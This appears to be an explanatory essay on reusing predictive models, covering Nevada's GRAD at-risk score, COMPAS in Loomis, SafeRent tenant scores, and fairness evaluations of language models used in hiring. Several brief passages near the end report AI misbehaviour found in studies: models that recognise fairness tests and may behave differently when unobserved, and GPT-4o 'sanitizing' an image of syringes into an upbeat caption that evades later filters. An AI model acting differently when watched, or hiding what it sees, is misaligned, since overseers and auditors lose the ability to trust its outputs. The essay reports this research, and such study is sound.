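The population differs mainly by age. Infinite Campus has shown Nevada figures suggesting that its predictions are right about 95% of the time. That is considerably better than predicting that every pupil will graduate on time, which would be right about 81% of the time, since roughly 19% of the state's pupils don't. But the company's founder, Charlie Kratsch, told Lieberman that the score is more reliable for a ninth-grader who has been in the state since kindergarten than for a third-grader. A teacher who knows the third-grader can ignore a doubtful warning, but the funding formula treats both scores alike. The director of one charter school that teaches all ages said the vast majority of its at-risk money was for elementary pupils, and he didn't believe they were the only ones at risk.

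The same error can also harm a pupil in one use and help them in the other. Lieberman cites an investigation by The Markup which found that a warning system in Wisconsin was wrong about students of colour far more often than about white students. A teacher who sees a false warning may expect less of the pupil, whereas a false warning in Nevada's funding formula brings the pupil's school $3,100. An audit that found the warnings unfair to Black pupils therefore wouldn't show whether the funding favoured or disadvantaged them.

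As for incentives, Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, published by an advocacy group in May 2026, quotes a principal whose school had lost an earlier grant after its results improved. Parents had asked why the school shouldn't "let it slide a year and get funding back". The complaint concerns a different programme and doesn't show that any school has lowered its pupils' GRAD scores. But some of the inputs would be easy to change. The score depends partly on how many incidents of bad behaviour a school has documented, and staff decide which ones to record. The legislature has foreseen this kind of problem elsewhere in the formula, since the same law sets out consequences for a district that deliberately reduces its enrolment.

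### What reduced the count

Before the change, Nevada counted pupils as at risk if they were eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches. Lieberman reports that the number of at-risk pupils fell from 288,000 in the 2022–23 school year to 63,000 in 2023–24, a drop of 78% (the article says "nearly 75 percent").

The Nevada Independent also gives the later figure as about 63,000. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation by the research organisation WestEd, counts 63,047 pupils but assigns them to 2022–23. Both figures refer to the same pupils, because the state bases each year's payments on the previous October's count.

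The score, the cut-off and a rule that excludes some pupils changed or limited the number. These effects are easy to estimate because Nevada had about 485,000 pupils.

| Step | Pupils |
|---|---|
| Eligible for at-risk funding under the lunch measure | About 288,000 |
| Lowest fifth of GRAD scores | About 97,000 |
| Lowest fifth, without English learners and pupils with disabilities | About 63,000 |

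The cut-off accounted for most of this. The exclusions removed another 34,000 pupils, or about 35% of the lowest fifth. That agrees with the evaluation, in which 21% of pupils with at-risk scores were English learners and 20% had a special education plan, with some in both groups. Schools still receive extra money for the excluded pupils through other parts of the formula.

The exclusions may not have contributed to the drop. The Nevada Department of Education's *Pupil-Centered Funding Plan At-Risk Definition Overview* (2024) shows that the State Board of Education adopted them in November 2020, well before the state used the score. If the state had already applied them to the 288,000, the new cut-off accounts for the whole drop.

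The score had little effect on how many pupils were counted, although it determined which ones. If Nevada had picked a fifth of its pupils by lottery, it would still have started with 97,000. Excluding English learners and pupils with disabilities would then have left at least 71,000, because those groups together make up at most 27% of all pupils. The real figure was lower because the algorithm gives pupils in those groups low scores more often than others.

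### Why a percentile fixes the number

A percentile cut-off is a rank. The state looks at all the scores, finds the value τ that has 20% of pupils at or below it, and labels everyone from there down. In a state with N pupils, ignoring ties,

pupils at or below τ = 0.20 × N

No term on the right-hand side measures need. In 2022–23 τ was 72, but if every pupil's score had risen by ten points, τ would have been 82 and the same pupils would have been labelled at risk. The invented example compares τ with a fixed cut-off, which labels every pupil whose chance of not graduating is above 30%.

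| Invented figures, per 1,000 pupils | Ordinary year | After a recession | After a successful programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled under a fixed 30% cut-off | 200 | 350 | 80 |
| Labelled under a lowest-fifth cut-off | 200 | 200 | 200 |

With a fixed cut-off, the state can't know in advance how many pupils it will have to fund. A percentile makes the budget predictable, but the label no longer shows how many pupils need help.

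A statewide rank also makes districts compete. If pupils in Las Vegas improve, pupils in Reno can fall into the lowest fifth without doing any worse. That may matter little to a school that uses the score for warnings, because its staff would look first at their own lowest scorers anyway.

State officials told Lieberman they were pleased that the share of pupils labeled at risk was now close to the 19% who don't graduate on time. The same match worried Mark Mathers, chief financial officer of the Washoe County schools. He said that if 20% of pupils were at risk and 20% failed to graduate, schools had done nothing for them. The two numbers are similar only because the legislature chose to label a fifth of pupils at risk. If the money worked and only 10% of pupils failed to graduate, Nevada would still label a fifth of all pupils at risk.

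### The state's reasons

The lunch measure had become much less useful. A federal rule lets a school offer free meals to everyone once more than 25% of its pupils qualify, down from 40%. Lieberman reports a preliminary estimate that 380,000 pupils, over 78% of the total, would soon be eligible. The Commission on School Funding (2025), which advises the state, called the measure "overly broad".

Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent at the education department, argued that the old method left only $200 to $300 for each pupil, too little to provide real services. Under the new method, $198.7 million provided about $3,100 per pupil. The same money would have come to roughly $520 each if it had been shared among 380,000 pupils.

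This is a good argument for a smaller group. It doesn't show that the GRAD score picks the right pupils, since any measure that selected 63,000 pupils would have produced the same amount per pupil. The department knew of at least one drawback early on. According to its history of the policy, the State Board heard in 2020 that the algorithm "lacks transparency", though it had the advantage of up-to-date data.

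The change was hard on some schools. Renee Fairless runs three charter schools with nearly 4,000 pupils. The number classed as at-risk fell from about 1,700 to 45, and she told Lieberman she was considering cuts to tutoring. The leader of another charter school said that only three of its 800 pupils qualified, and that all three had already graduated because of the one-year lag.

### What the WestEd evaluation found

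Tanner and colleagues analysed the two years of data available, 2022–23 and 2023–24. They found large differences in who had an at-risk score, before the exclusions:

| Group | Share with an at-risk score |
|---|---|
| Black | 46% |
| Hispanic | 23% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 23% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 22% |
| White | 9% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Boys | 24% |
| Girls | 17% |

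Black pupils made up 12% of the state's pupils and 28% of those labelled at risk. This could be sensible, since the money that comes with the label may be going to schools that have served Black pupils badly. But Kratsch said in 2024 that race and gender were among the 75 factors, and that the company was considering removing them. Tanner and colleagues assumed that the algorithm predicts graduation accurately and studied what would follow. They didn't test whether the score is calibrated for Black and White pupils.

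The score overlaps heavily with measures of poverty. Of the at-risk pupils, 96% were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 82% of all pupils. Direct certification, a stricter measure that counts children whose families already receive certain kinds of public assistance, covered 74% of at-risk pupils and 42% of all pupils. At-risk pupils did worse on state tests, with 60% at the lowest of four levels in English, compared with 26% of other pupils.

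Tanner and colleagues take the overlap as some evidence of face validity, but it is weak evidence. Economic circumstances and school results are among the score's inputs, so some overlap was bound to appear. The reverse figures are also less reassuring. Only 39% of the pupils at the lowest level in English had an at-risk score, and only 36% of directly certified pupils did, according to the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025). The evaluation didn't test how well the score measures need, so it doesn't show whether the rest can manage without extra money.

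Part of the evaluation bears on whether the pupils most at risk are also those who gain most from help. Nevada rates schools from one to five stars and gives extra support to those with one. Tanner and colleagues compared schools just below the one-star threshold with schools just above it, which should be alike in most other ways. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the one-star rating raised maths scores by 0.33 standard deviations for all pupils but by 0.20 for at-risk pupils. English scores rose by 0.29 for all pupils and 0.08 for at-risk pupils, though the at-risk figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pupils with the lowest GRAD scores therefore seem to have gained less from this kind of help than their classmates. The comparison measured the effect of supporting whole schools, so it can't show how much the at-risk money achieves, and the maths result for at-risk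 pupils was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

### Swings from year to year

The number of funded at-risk pupils fell by only 3.6% between the two years, but 47% of the pupils in the first year's count weren't in the second. Of the original group, 17% had left the state's public schools, 3% had moved to another funding category, and 27% (16,984 pupils) were no longer in the lowest fifth. If Nevada had used direct certification, only 12% would have lost eligibility because their status changed.

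The counts also changed sharply in some districts. Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost 1,833 of its 5,057 pupils, or 36%, a loss worth about $6 million at the fiscal year 2025 rate. Under direct certification, its count would have fallen by 7%. Clark County's count fell by only 49 pupils from 53,670.

The evaluation doesn't establish Educate Nevada Now's claim that the formula punishes success by taking funding away from pupils once the extra help starts to work. The state first used the score to fund at-risk pupils in July 2023 and took the second count that October, so the new payments had little time to change anyone's results. A pupil could also leave the lowest fifth because other pupils' scores fell, or because Infinite Campus had changed the algorithm, which it retrains about once a year. These explanations have different policy implications, but two annual counts can't distinguish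 between them.

The instability is a problem whatever caused it. A warning should change quickly when a pupil starts missing school, but a school can't hire a tutor in September and dismiss them when the scores change. One remedy is to average the counts over several years. A two-year average would have cut Washoe's loss from 36% to 18%, though the state would have paid for some pupils who no longer qualified. Knight suggested reducing the money gradually as scores rise, so that a school would lose a little of a pupil's funding, instead of all of it, when the pupil's score went from 72 to 73.

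A larger group would also be steadier, but each pupil would get less money. Direct certification would have covered about 150,000 pupils by the estimate in the commission's minutes, or 90,000 to 100,000 according to Educate Nevada Now. Split among 150,000 pupils, the $198.7 million would come to about $1,300 each.

### Whether Nevada still uses the score

The score still seems to be in use in late 2026. In May, Educate Nevada Now described it as the current method and said Clark County's schools had lost $36 million in at-risk funding over the school year. State law still included the fixed fifth after the April revision.

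Officials have wanted to change it for some time. The Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) records that the commission voted in March 2024 to remove the fifth from the law and let the State Board set the number of pupils every two years. In May 2026, this was one of four possible topics for the single bill the commission may submit to the 2027 legislature. In November, *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (Hernandez, 2026) reported that officials were proposing changes to give more stability to districts with falling enrolment.

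The law lets the State Board choose the measure, so the board could replace the GRAD score without new legislation. Any replacement would still have to identify a fifth of the pupils until the legislature changes that cut-off.

The commission has also considered the rule that pays a school only the highest extra amount a pupil qualifies for. The Commission on School Funding's *Minutes Summary* (2026) reports that 28% of pupils in the extra-funding categories qualify for more than one. In February the commission supported paying for several categories at once, except for special education, if the state provides more money. Paying for every category in full would cost about $200 million. If the rule changed, a school could receive both amounts for an English learner who is also unlikely to graduate, which no improvement to the score could achieve.

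### COMPAS at sentencing

When an American court uses COMPAS to help decide a sentence, the data and the score stay the same, but the action based on them becomes much more severe. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered this use in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge cited the rating when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

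According to the court's opinion, COMPAS was meant to help the corrections department make decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and its developers hadn't designed it for sentencing. The two uses differ on most of the seven points:

- **Question.** The department wants to know what might stop someone from reoffending, while a judge also has to decide how much punishment the crime deserves.
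- **Population.** The developer had compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.
- **Action and errors.** A person wrongly rated high-risk might have to attend an unnecessary course in one case and spend extra years in prison in the other.
- **Cut-off.** COMPAS ranks people in tenths against a reference group, so "high risk" means riskier than most of that group, much as "at risk" does in Nevada. It doesn't tell a judge what probability of reoffending would justify prison.
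- **Time horizon.** The tool predicts a new arrest within two years, which says little about someone who will leave prison in six.
- **Incentive.** An honest answer to the questionnaire could get someone suitable treatment, but at sentencing it could lengthen their prison term.

The court upheld the sentence because the judge had enough other reasons for it. It allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider the score when deciding whether an offender could live safely in the community under supervision, as long as the score isn't the deciding factor. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a judge who decides that someone can't live safely in the community will usually send them to prison.

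The court also required that the report a judge receives before sentencing carry warnings about the tool, including that it wasn't developed for sentencing. The warnings help, but they leave each judge to work out how far to discount the score. Validating the tool on Wisconsin defendants would have been more useful, though it would only have answered the objection about population. It could have shown that the score predicts arrests as well in Milwaukee as elsewhere, but arrests still wouldn't measure how much punishment someone deserves.

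### Tenant scores and housing vouchers

Tenant screening companies sell landlords scores based partly on credit records, which creditors report mainly for use in lending. *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a federal lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in 2022, concerned the use of such a score for people with housing vouchers, through which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a voucher, applied for an apartment in 2021, and the management company rejected her because of her SafeRent score. According to the complaint, the score included debts unrelated to rent and did not account for the voucher, although vouchers cover about 73% of the rent on average.

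Here the action stayed the same, but the population changed, and so did the landlord's likely loss. Suppose the rent is $2,000 a month. If an ordinary tenant stops paying for three months, the landlord loses $6,000. If a tenant whose voucher covers 73% does the same, the landlord loses $1,620, because the agency keeps paying its share. A voucher holder's share also normally depends on their income, so it can fall if they lose their job, while an ordinary tenant would still owe the full rent. A cut-off that makes sense for ordinary tenants could therefore be much too strict for voucher holders.

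The lawsuit claimed that this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants, and in July 2023 the court allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and agreed to a settlement of about $2.3 million, which the court approved in November 2024. The company also agreed that for five years it would stop providing its scores for applicants with vouchers and would have an outside party validate any new score meant for them.

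Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the score predicted poorly for voucher holders. Credit history could still predict whether tenants pay their own share of the rent or break the lease in other ways. Testing this would require records of what happened to voucher tenants with different scores.

### When reuse is justified

Reusing a model is easiest to defend when the question is the same and the errors do no more harm than before. With little further testing, the sales firm could use its budget forecast to decide how much stock to order, because the forecast would still be predicting total sales over the same year. A school district in another state could use the GRAD score to warn teachers, provided it checked the predictions on its own pupils.

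When more has changed, the institution needs evidence from the place where it plans to use the model. Maghool and Ceravolo distinguish internal validity (whether a model behaves as it does because of its intended design) from external validity (whether it still performs well outside the original test conditions). A vendor's evidence can establish internal validity, but external validity depends on the people and the setting.

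Some of this evidence is easy to gather. Nevada has had a contract with Infinite Campus since 2016, so before July 2023 the state might have used older records to calculate scores and the funding each school would have received. This trial could have exposed Washoe's swings and the handful of pupils at some charter schools before anyone lost money. A similar trial could also compare the GRAD score with direct certification, or with the simpler index that commission members proposed in November 2025, which would approximate the score with fewer variables. If a simple public measure identifies nearly the same pupils, there is little reason to use a complicated private one. Schools might find a simple index easier to manipulate, though, so the state would still have to watch for sudden changes in the inputs.

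Other evidence takes longer to collect. To check a tenant score, a researcher could follow 900 voucher holders for a year. If all 900 had scores in the same range and 10% missed their share of the rent, the estimate would have a standard error of one percentage point. The sample would have to include tenants whose landlords didn't use the score, because a landlord who rejects everyone below the cut-off never learns whether they would have paid.

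For Nevada, the hardest question is whether extra money helps these pupils more than it would help others. Researchers could compare the graduation rates of pupils who score 72 and 73, on either side of the cut-off, because the two groups are probably very similar but the state pays extra for only one. But the money goes to the district or charter school, and if the school spends it on smaller classes for everyone, both groups would benefit and the comparison would miss the effect. It would be more informative to compare schools that had many pupils just below the cut-off with schools that had many just above it, though a small state has few schools to compare.

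An institution can't always wait for such results. Nevada had a failing measure and a budget to distribute, and keeping the lunch count would also have had drawbacks. In that position, temporarily reusing a model can be reasonable if the institution phases it in, limits how much any school can lose in a year, and sets a date for deciding whether to continue. Kratsch told Lieberman that his company builds the score and isn't qualified to recommend where a state should draw the line, so Nevada had to decide that itself.

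## Framing the question when the model is a general-purpose language model

Nevada's graduation score had a single target that anyone could compare with the state's new question, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, then adjust it using ratings of its answers. A recruiter, a loan officer and a nurse might all use the same model, but none of them is trying to predict the next word or a rater's preference.

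Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a language model's training text also has no identifiable target population, because it isn't a database of people and their characteristics.

Most of the problem formulation therefore falls to the deployer, the institution that puts the model to use. The deployer states the question in the prompt (the written instructions), defines the construct in the scoring rubric, and determines what kind of decision rule can follow by choosing the output format. A recruiter can change all three in a minute without collecting any data or telling anyone.

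### Three prompts for one vacancy

Suppose the sales firm asks a language model to rank applicants for a job. The advertised requirements are two years in sales, a driving licence and fluent Spanish. Ana meets all three requirements and has an average sales record. Ben has the best sales record but speaks no Spanish. Carl has a licence but little experience, and he went to the same university as most of the sales team.

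| The firm asks for a ranking by | Who might come first | Construct implied | What would validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fit" | Carl | Unclear, perhaps similarity to current staff | Managers rate the same applicants separately, using a written definition, and agree |
| Likely performance | Ben | How well each person would sell if hired | Scores saved before hiring match later results |
| Whether they meet the stated requirements | Ana | The qualifications in the advertisement | People who know the job reach the same answers from the same résumés |

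"Fit" is the hardest to validate because the firm hasn't said what it means. If its own managers disagree about who fits, there is no right answer for the model to match. The firm could define fit, for example as being willing to travel and to share customers with colleagues, but it would then do better to use that definition in the prompt instead of the word "fit".

Likely performance has a clearer meaning, but the firm can't validate the model's scores by reading its explanations, however sensible they sound. It would have to save the scores, hire some people with low ones, and later compare everyone's results, allowing for differences in territory. It would also have to word the prompt carefully. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tested a prompt for Malt, a freelancing platform. The prompt instructed Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to evaluate each person's "hiring probability" for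 a project, which is a prediction about what clients will do. If clients tend to pass over good freelancers from some group, an accurate answer will rank those freelancers lower.

Stated requirements are the easiest to check, because the evidence is in the résumé. The firm can also delete a qualification from a résumé and see whether the model's answer changes. But these checks can't show that the requirements suit the job. If the firm's customers all speak English, the model could check for Spanish perfectly and still exclude Ben for no good reason.

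### How the output format changes the decision

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran this kind of deletion test on four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. For each of 14 Indian job descriptions, they started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. The models judged these in six formats, including a yes-or-no decision, a score out of 100, and a rubric that marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear.

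Scores out of 100 reflected the changes best. For a software engineering job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no decision instead, the model shortlisted every version every time. A firm using yes-or-no decisions would have had no sign that the model was ignoring the job's requirements.

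The rubric is the closest match to the stated-requirements prompt. All four models reliably marked added qualifications as present, but their success at identifying missing ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The firm therefore needs to test its own model, even on a question as simple as whether a résumé mentions a skill.

Scores also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a score of 65 roughly corresponds to a yes from the first and a no from the second. A firm that switched models and kept its old cut-off would change its decision rule without meaning to.

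A format can also make a useless model look fair. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), researchers told nine models to act as hiring managers. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate, so comparing their selection rates between groups would have shown no disparity, even though neither model was distinguishing between candidates.

### Why a general bias test may not carry over

Developers often report how their models do on standard bias tests. In one called BBQ, a passage might describe two people coming into a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair. The question is which of them couldn't understand the discussion, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

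Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, call tests like this "trick tests", because few people would ever ask a model such a question. They tested whether trick tests predict bias in what they call RUTEd evaluations, which are grounded in realistic use and tangible effects. They compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM on gender stereotypes about 40 occupations. The trick tests used isolated sentences, and one measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow "accountant is". In the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English.

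The researchers applied the same three measures to both kinds of test: how far the results leaned towards men overall, how far each occupation was from an even split, and how closely the results followed stereotypes. These measures can give different results even for the same set of stories. If every engineer were a man and every nurse a woman, the overall lean would be zero, but the distance from an even split would be at its maximum.

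Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on all three trick-test measures. Across the nine combinations of those measures with the three realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two, while picking one of the three sizes at random would have been right in three on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Results also differed across the realistic tasks, so the sales firm couldn't infer much about résumés from a good result on bedtime stories. The study covered old models and a single kind of bias, so some of today's benchmarks may still be predictive. But its results put the burden on anyone who relies on a benchmark to show that it predicts unfairness in their own use.

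A benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour for a particular use. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. But a difference is sometimes correct. For example, if an American shop bans headwear at work, the law may require it to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that advised the shop to treat the two alike would be giving bad advice.

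They built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it doesn't. They then calculated two scores:

- Difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for one
- Contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

Suppose a model draws the correct distinction in 600 of the 1,000 questions that need one, and also distinguishes between groups in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Guessing would score about a third on each.

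Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, the two that did best on existing benchmarks, scored at least 0.95 on those but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Half of the new benchmarks depend on value judgments, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, and people who reject those judgments can reasonably ignore the scores on that half.

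### Whether a general model can be fair at all

Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental. Different uses need different information. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing everything related to sex from the model would make it worse for the doctor, while leaving it in could let an applicant's sex affect the lender's results.

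Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that, apart from trivial cases, no model can be fair on every population it might be applied to. Developers of a conventional model can at least aim for fairness in one county, but developers of a language model don't know which counties or decisions their customers have in mind. A deployer also can't assume that combining parts that each passed a fairness test will produce a fair system, because two fair models can produce an unfair result when one uses the other's output.

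The argument is persuasive against a developer who advertises a model as fair in general, but less so against the sales firm, which only needs the model to rank its own applicants fairly. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations for specific contexts. They also concede that they haven't derived their claims mathematically and that a new framework might get around the difficulties.

### Experiments that change the question

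Many audits hold the prompt fixed and change only the applicant. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names, which were typically Black or White, and required a one-word answer on whether to call each person. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. These results all come from a single question, and a firm that asks a different one might get different results.

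Two experiments published in autumn 2026 changed the question but kept the applicants the same. In November, *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) reported on 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each described two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The researchers asked who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it.

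They wanted models to treat the two people equally when deciding, but not necessarily when predicting, since real institutions do discriminate. Their main measure is

separation = share treated equally when deciding − share treated equally when predicting

Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two equally in 79% of decisions and about 24% of predictions, for a separation of 0.55. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, largely because it treated people equally whichever question it was asked. That could be a fault if a civil rights group wanted a forecast of discrimination, but it could also be reasonable caution about guessing. The score doesn't show which, because it doesn't measure whether the predictions were accurate.

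The average separation across all six models was close to zero in hiring and slightly negative in housing. The decision prompt in these scenarios required the model to select one candidate, so it couldn't treat the candidates equally without disobeying. When the models did choose, they favoured whoever was listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to prefer privileged candidates only because the researchers had always listed them first. After the researchers reversed the order and averaged the results, its hiring choices leaned slightly towards the marginalised candidate.

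*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people at a time. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants against each other. If that pattern held generally, a firm could reverse a bias just by changing the output format.

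Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 comparisons between racial groups, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Their hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest in the charitable-aid study, but a penalty of that size could have gone undetected in lending and triage. They also used only 12 base profiles in each field and indicated race only through names. None of these experiments covers public benefits, for which the charitable-aid study is the closest comparison.

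In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, position in the list mattered at least as much as race, and the first person listed gained about a tenth of a place. Roy and colleagues found the opposite: stronger résumés were more likely to win when they came last. A firm therefore can't assume which position has the advantage and has to run each comparison in several orders and average the results.

A model can look fair on one output and unfair on another, even with the same applicants. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. The lists of suitable jobs differed much less, leaning only slightly towards management for men, so an auditor who checked only those lists could have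 missed most of the problem.

Part of the salary gap came from wording the researchers added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women, which an employer might consider relevant. When they kept that wording the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns, the male version still got a higher estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. This may help explain why Keita and colleagues found a gap and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't, though the two studies also used different models and asked different questions.

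### When the input doesn't suit the instructions

A prompt that is sensible for most inputs can fail on ones its writer didn't expect. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest (2025) describe such failures in content recommendation systems. In one example, they told GPT-4o to write image captions in a positive, uplifting tone and gave it a picture of used syringes. It wrote a cheerful caption about keeping communities clean and green that didn't mention the syringes. Without the instruction about tone, it described them accurately.

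They call this "sanitization". It can defeat later safety checks, because a filter that reads only the caption has nothing to flag. The remedy is to check the input and the output together.

Instructions meant to protect people can cause similar problems. Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest related searches for "outfits for women 50+" without mentioning the user's sensitive attributes. Its suggestions, such as classic wardrobe staples, left out the age the user had deliberately included. Similarly, a hiring prompt that forbade any mention of family could remove an applicant's explanation for a career break but leave the gap. These examples were chosen to illustrate a type of harm, so they don't show how often it happens.

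### Redirecting a model without retraining it

Language models are hard to evaluate because they are flexible, but that flexibility could also make them easier to correct. If the sales firm's old forecasting model had the wrong target, its developers would need new records and would have to retrain it. With a language model, the firm can replace "fit" with a list of requirements the same afternoon, and its managers can read and debate the new prompt. A language model's response could also include a question about the ranking's purpose, or a warning that a résumé doesn't contain the information needed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in any context.

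The evidence is best for redirecting a model with a specific question. Without retraining, both Claude models in the Bhargava experiment changed their answers substantially when asked what should happen instead of what was likely. But the effect was sensitive to wording. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" shifted a model's average separation by as much as 0.46, but never changed its sign.

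General appeals to be fair have done worse. Wang and colleagues tried four such prompts on three of their larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that they were not. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that telling four smaller models to give identical candidates identical scores reduced the average disparity between ethnic groups only from 0.067 to 0.061. When Keita and colleagues told models to act as a senior HR expert with fairness training, the salary gap grew in some and shrank in others. They also cite a 2025 study in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. The remaining bias favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

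There is less evidence on whether models ask about purpose. Herlihy and colleagues describe earlier research on chatbots that received vague requests for recommendations. A chatbot could answer directly, hedge or ask a question, and off-the-shelf models often chose badly. One likely reason is that the people who rate answers during training usually see a single exchange, so they can't reward a question that would have led to a better answer later. The researchers improved the models' choices by adding learned instructions to the prompt, again without retraining. But it is much easier to find out what someone wants to buy than what an employer means by a good salesperson.

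The output format also affects whether a model can flag an unsuitable request. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and their models tied every set of applicants with identical files. When Bhargava and colleagues told models to select one of two equally qualified people for a job, Claude Opus 4.6 declined in about 15% of scenarios and GPT-OSS 120B in about 3%. Gao and colleagues used a yes-or-no prompt, which did not allow the model to ask a question or object.

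Even the ties are only limited evidence of good judgment. Vohra and Ravikiran's models usually identified the sets of identical files as fairness tests when asked what they were for, so they may behave differently when nobody seems to be testing them. None of these experiments tested whether a model can recognise that the employer has asked the wrong question, which is harder than recognising that two applicants are equal. The sales firm could test this by giving its model only sales figures and asking who should become a manager, with "cannot tell from this information" as a permitted answer. It would also need to include requests the model can properly answer, since a useless model that always chose "cannot tell" would pass the first test.

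## Recording the intended use and checking that it is kept

The sales firm needs only a minute to change the question it asks its language model. Unless somebody wrote down the original question, nobody can show later that it changed. A use record is a short document in which an institution states what a model is for. Unlike the substitution log, which traces how developers arrived at a target, it describes the finished model for people who weren't involved in building it.

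The specimen below is for an invented system at a water company, which phones households to offer them payment plans.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision supported | Which 400 households to phone each month with the offer of a payment plan |
| Target variable | Whether a household misses two or more bills in the next six months. This is a proxy for being unable to afford water, and it leaves out people who pay by cutting back on food |
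| Population | Household accounts at least a year old, except tenants whose landlord pays the bill |
| Permitted actions | One phone call and one letter, which the household can ignore |
| Excluded uses | Cutting off supply, demanding deposits, choosing whom to send to debt collectors, and giving scores to landlords or lenders |
| Evidence | In last year's records, 180 of the 400 highest-scoring households (45%) missed two bills. In a randomised trial, the call lowered this to 36%. Nobody has tested the model on homes with prepayment meters |
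| Changes that trigger a new review | Any new action or new recipient of the scores, more than 600 calls a month, a price rise above 10%, retraining, or a year since the last review |

The excluded uses are the hardest entry to write well. The company's debt collectors would find these scores useful, so the record has to exclude debt collection by name. A general warning against "high-stakes use" would be easier to write, but each department could decide that its own use wasn't high-stakes.

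The triggers should be events that ordinary staff can notice. A steep price rise is one example, because the households it pushes into arrears could look nothing like those in the training data. Calls are limited because the evidence covers only the top 400 households, and those further down the list are less likely to need help. The record also needs an owner with the authority to suspend the model.

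### Model cards and what people put in them

The best-known record of this kind is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card is a page or two that accompanies a model and covers who built it, what data they used and how well it performs for different groups. Its section on intended use covers primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses (*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, 2026). A sample card in the 2019 paper, for a smile detector, ruled out using it to detect emotions because the labels recorded how a face looked rather than what the person felt.

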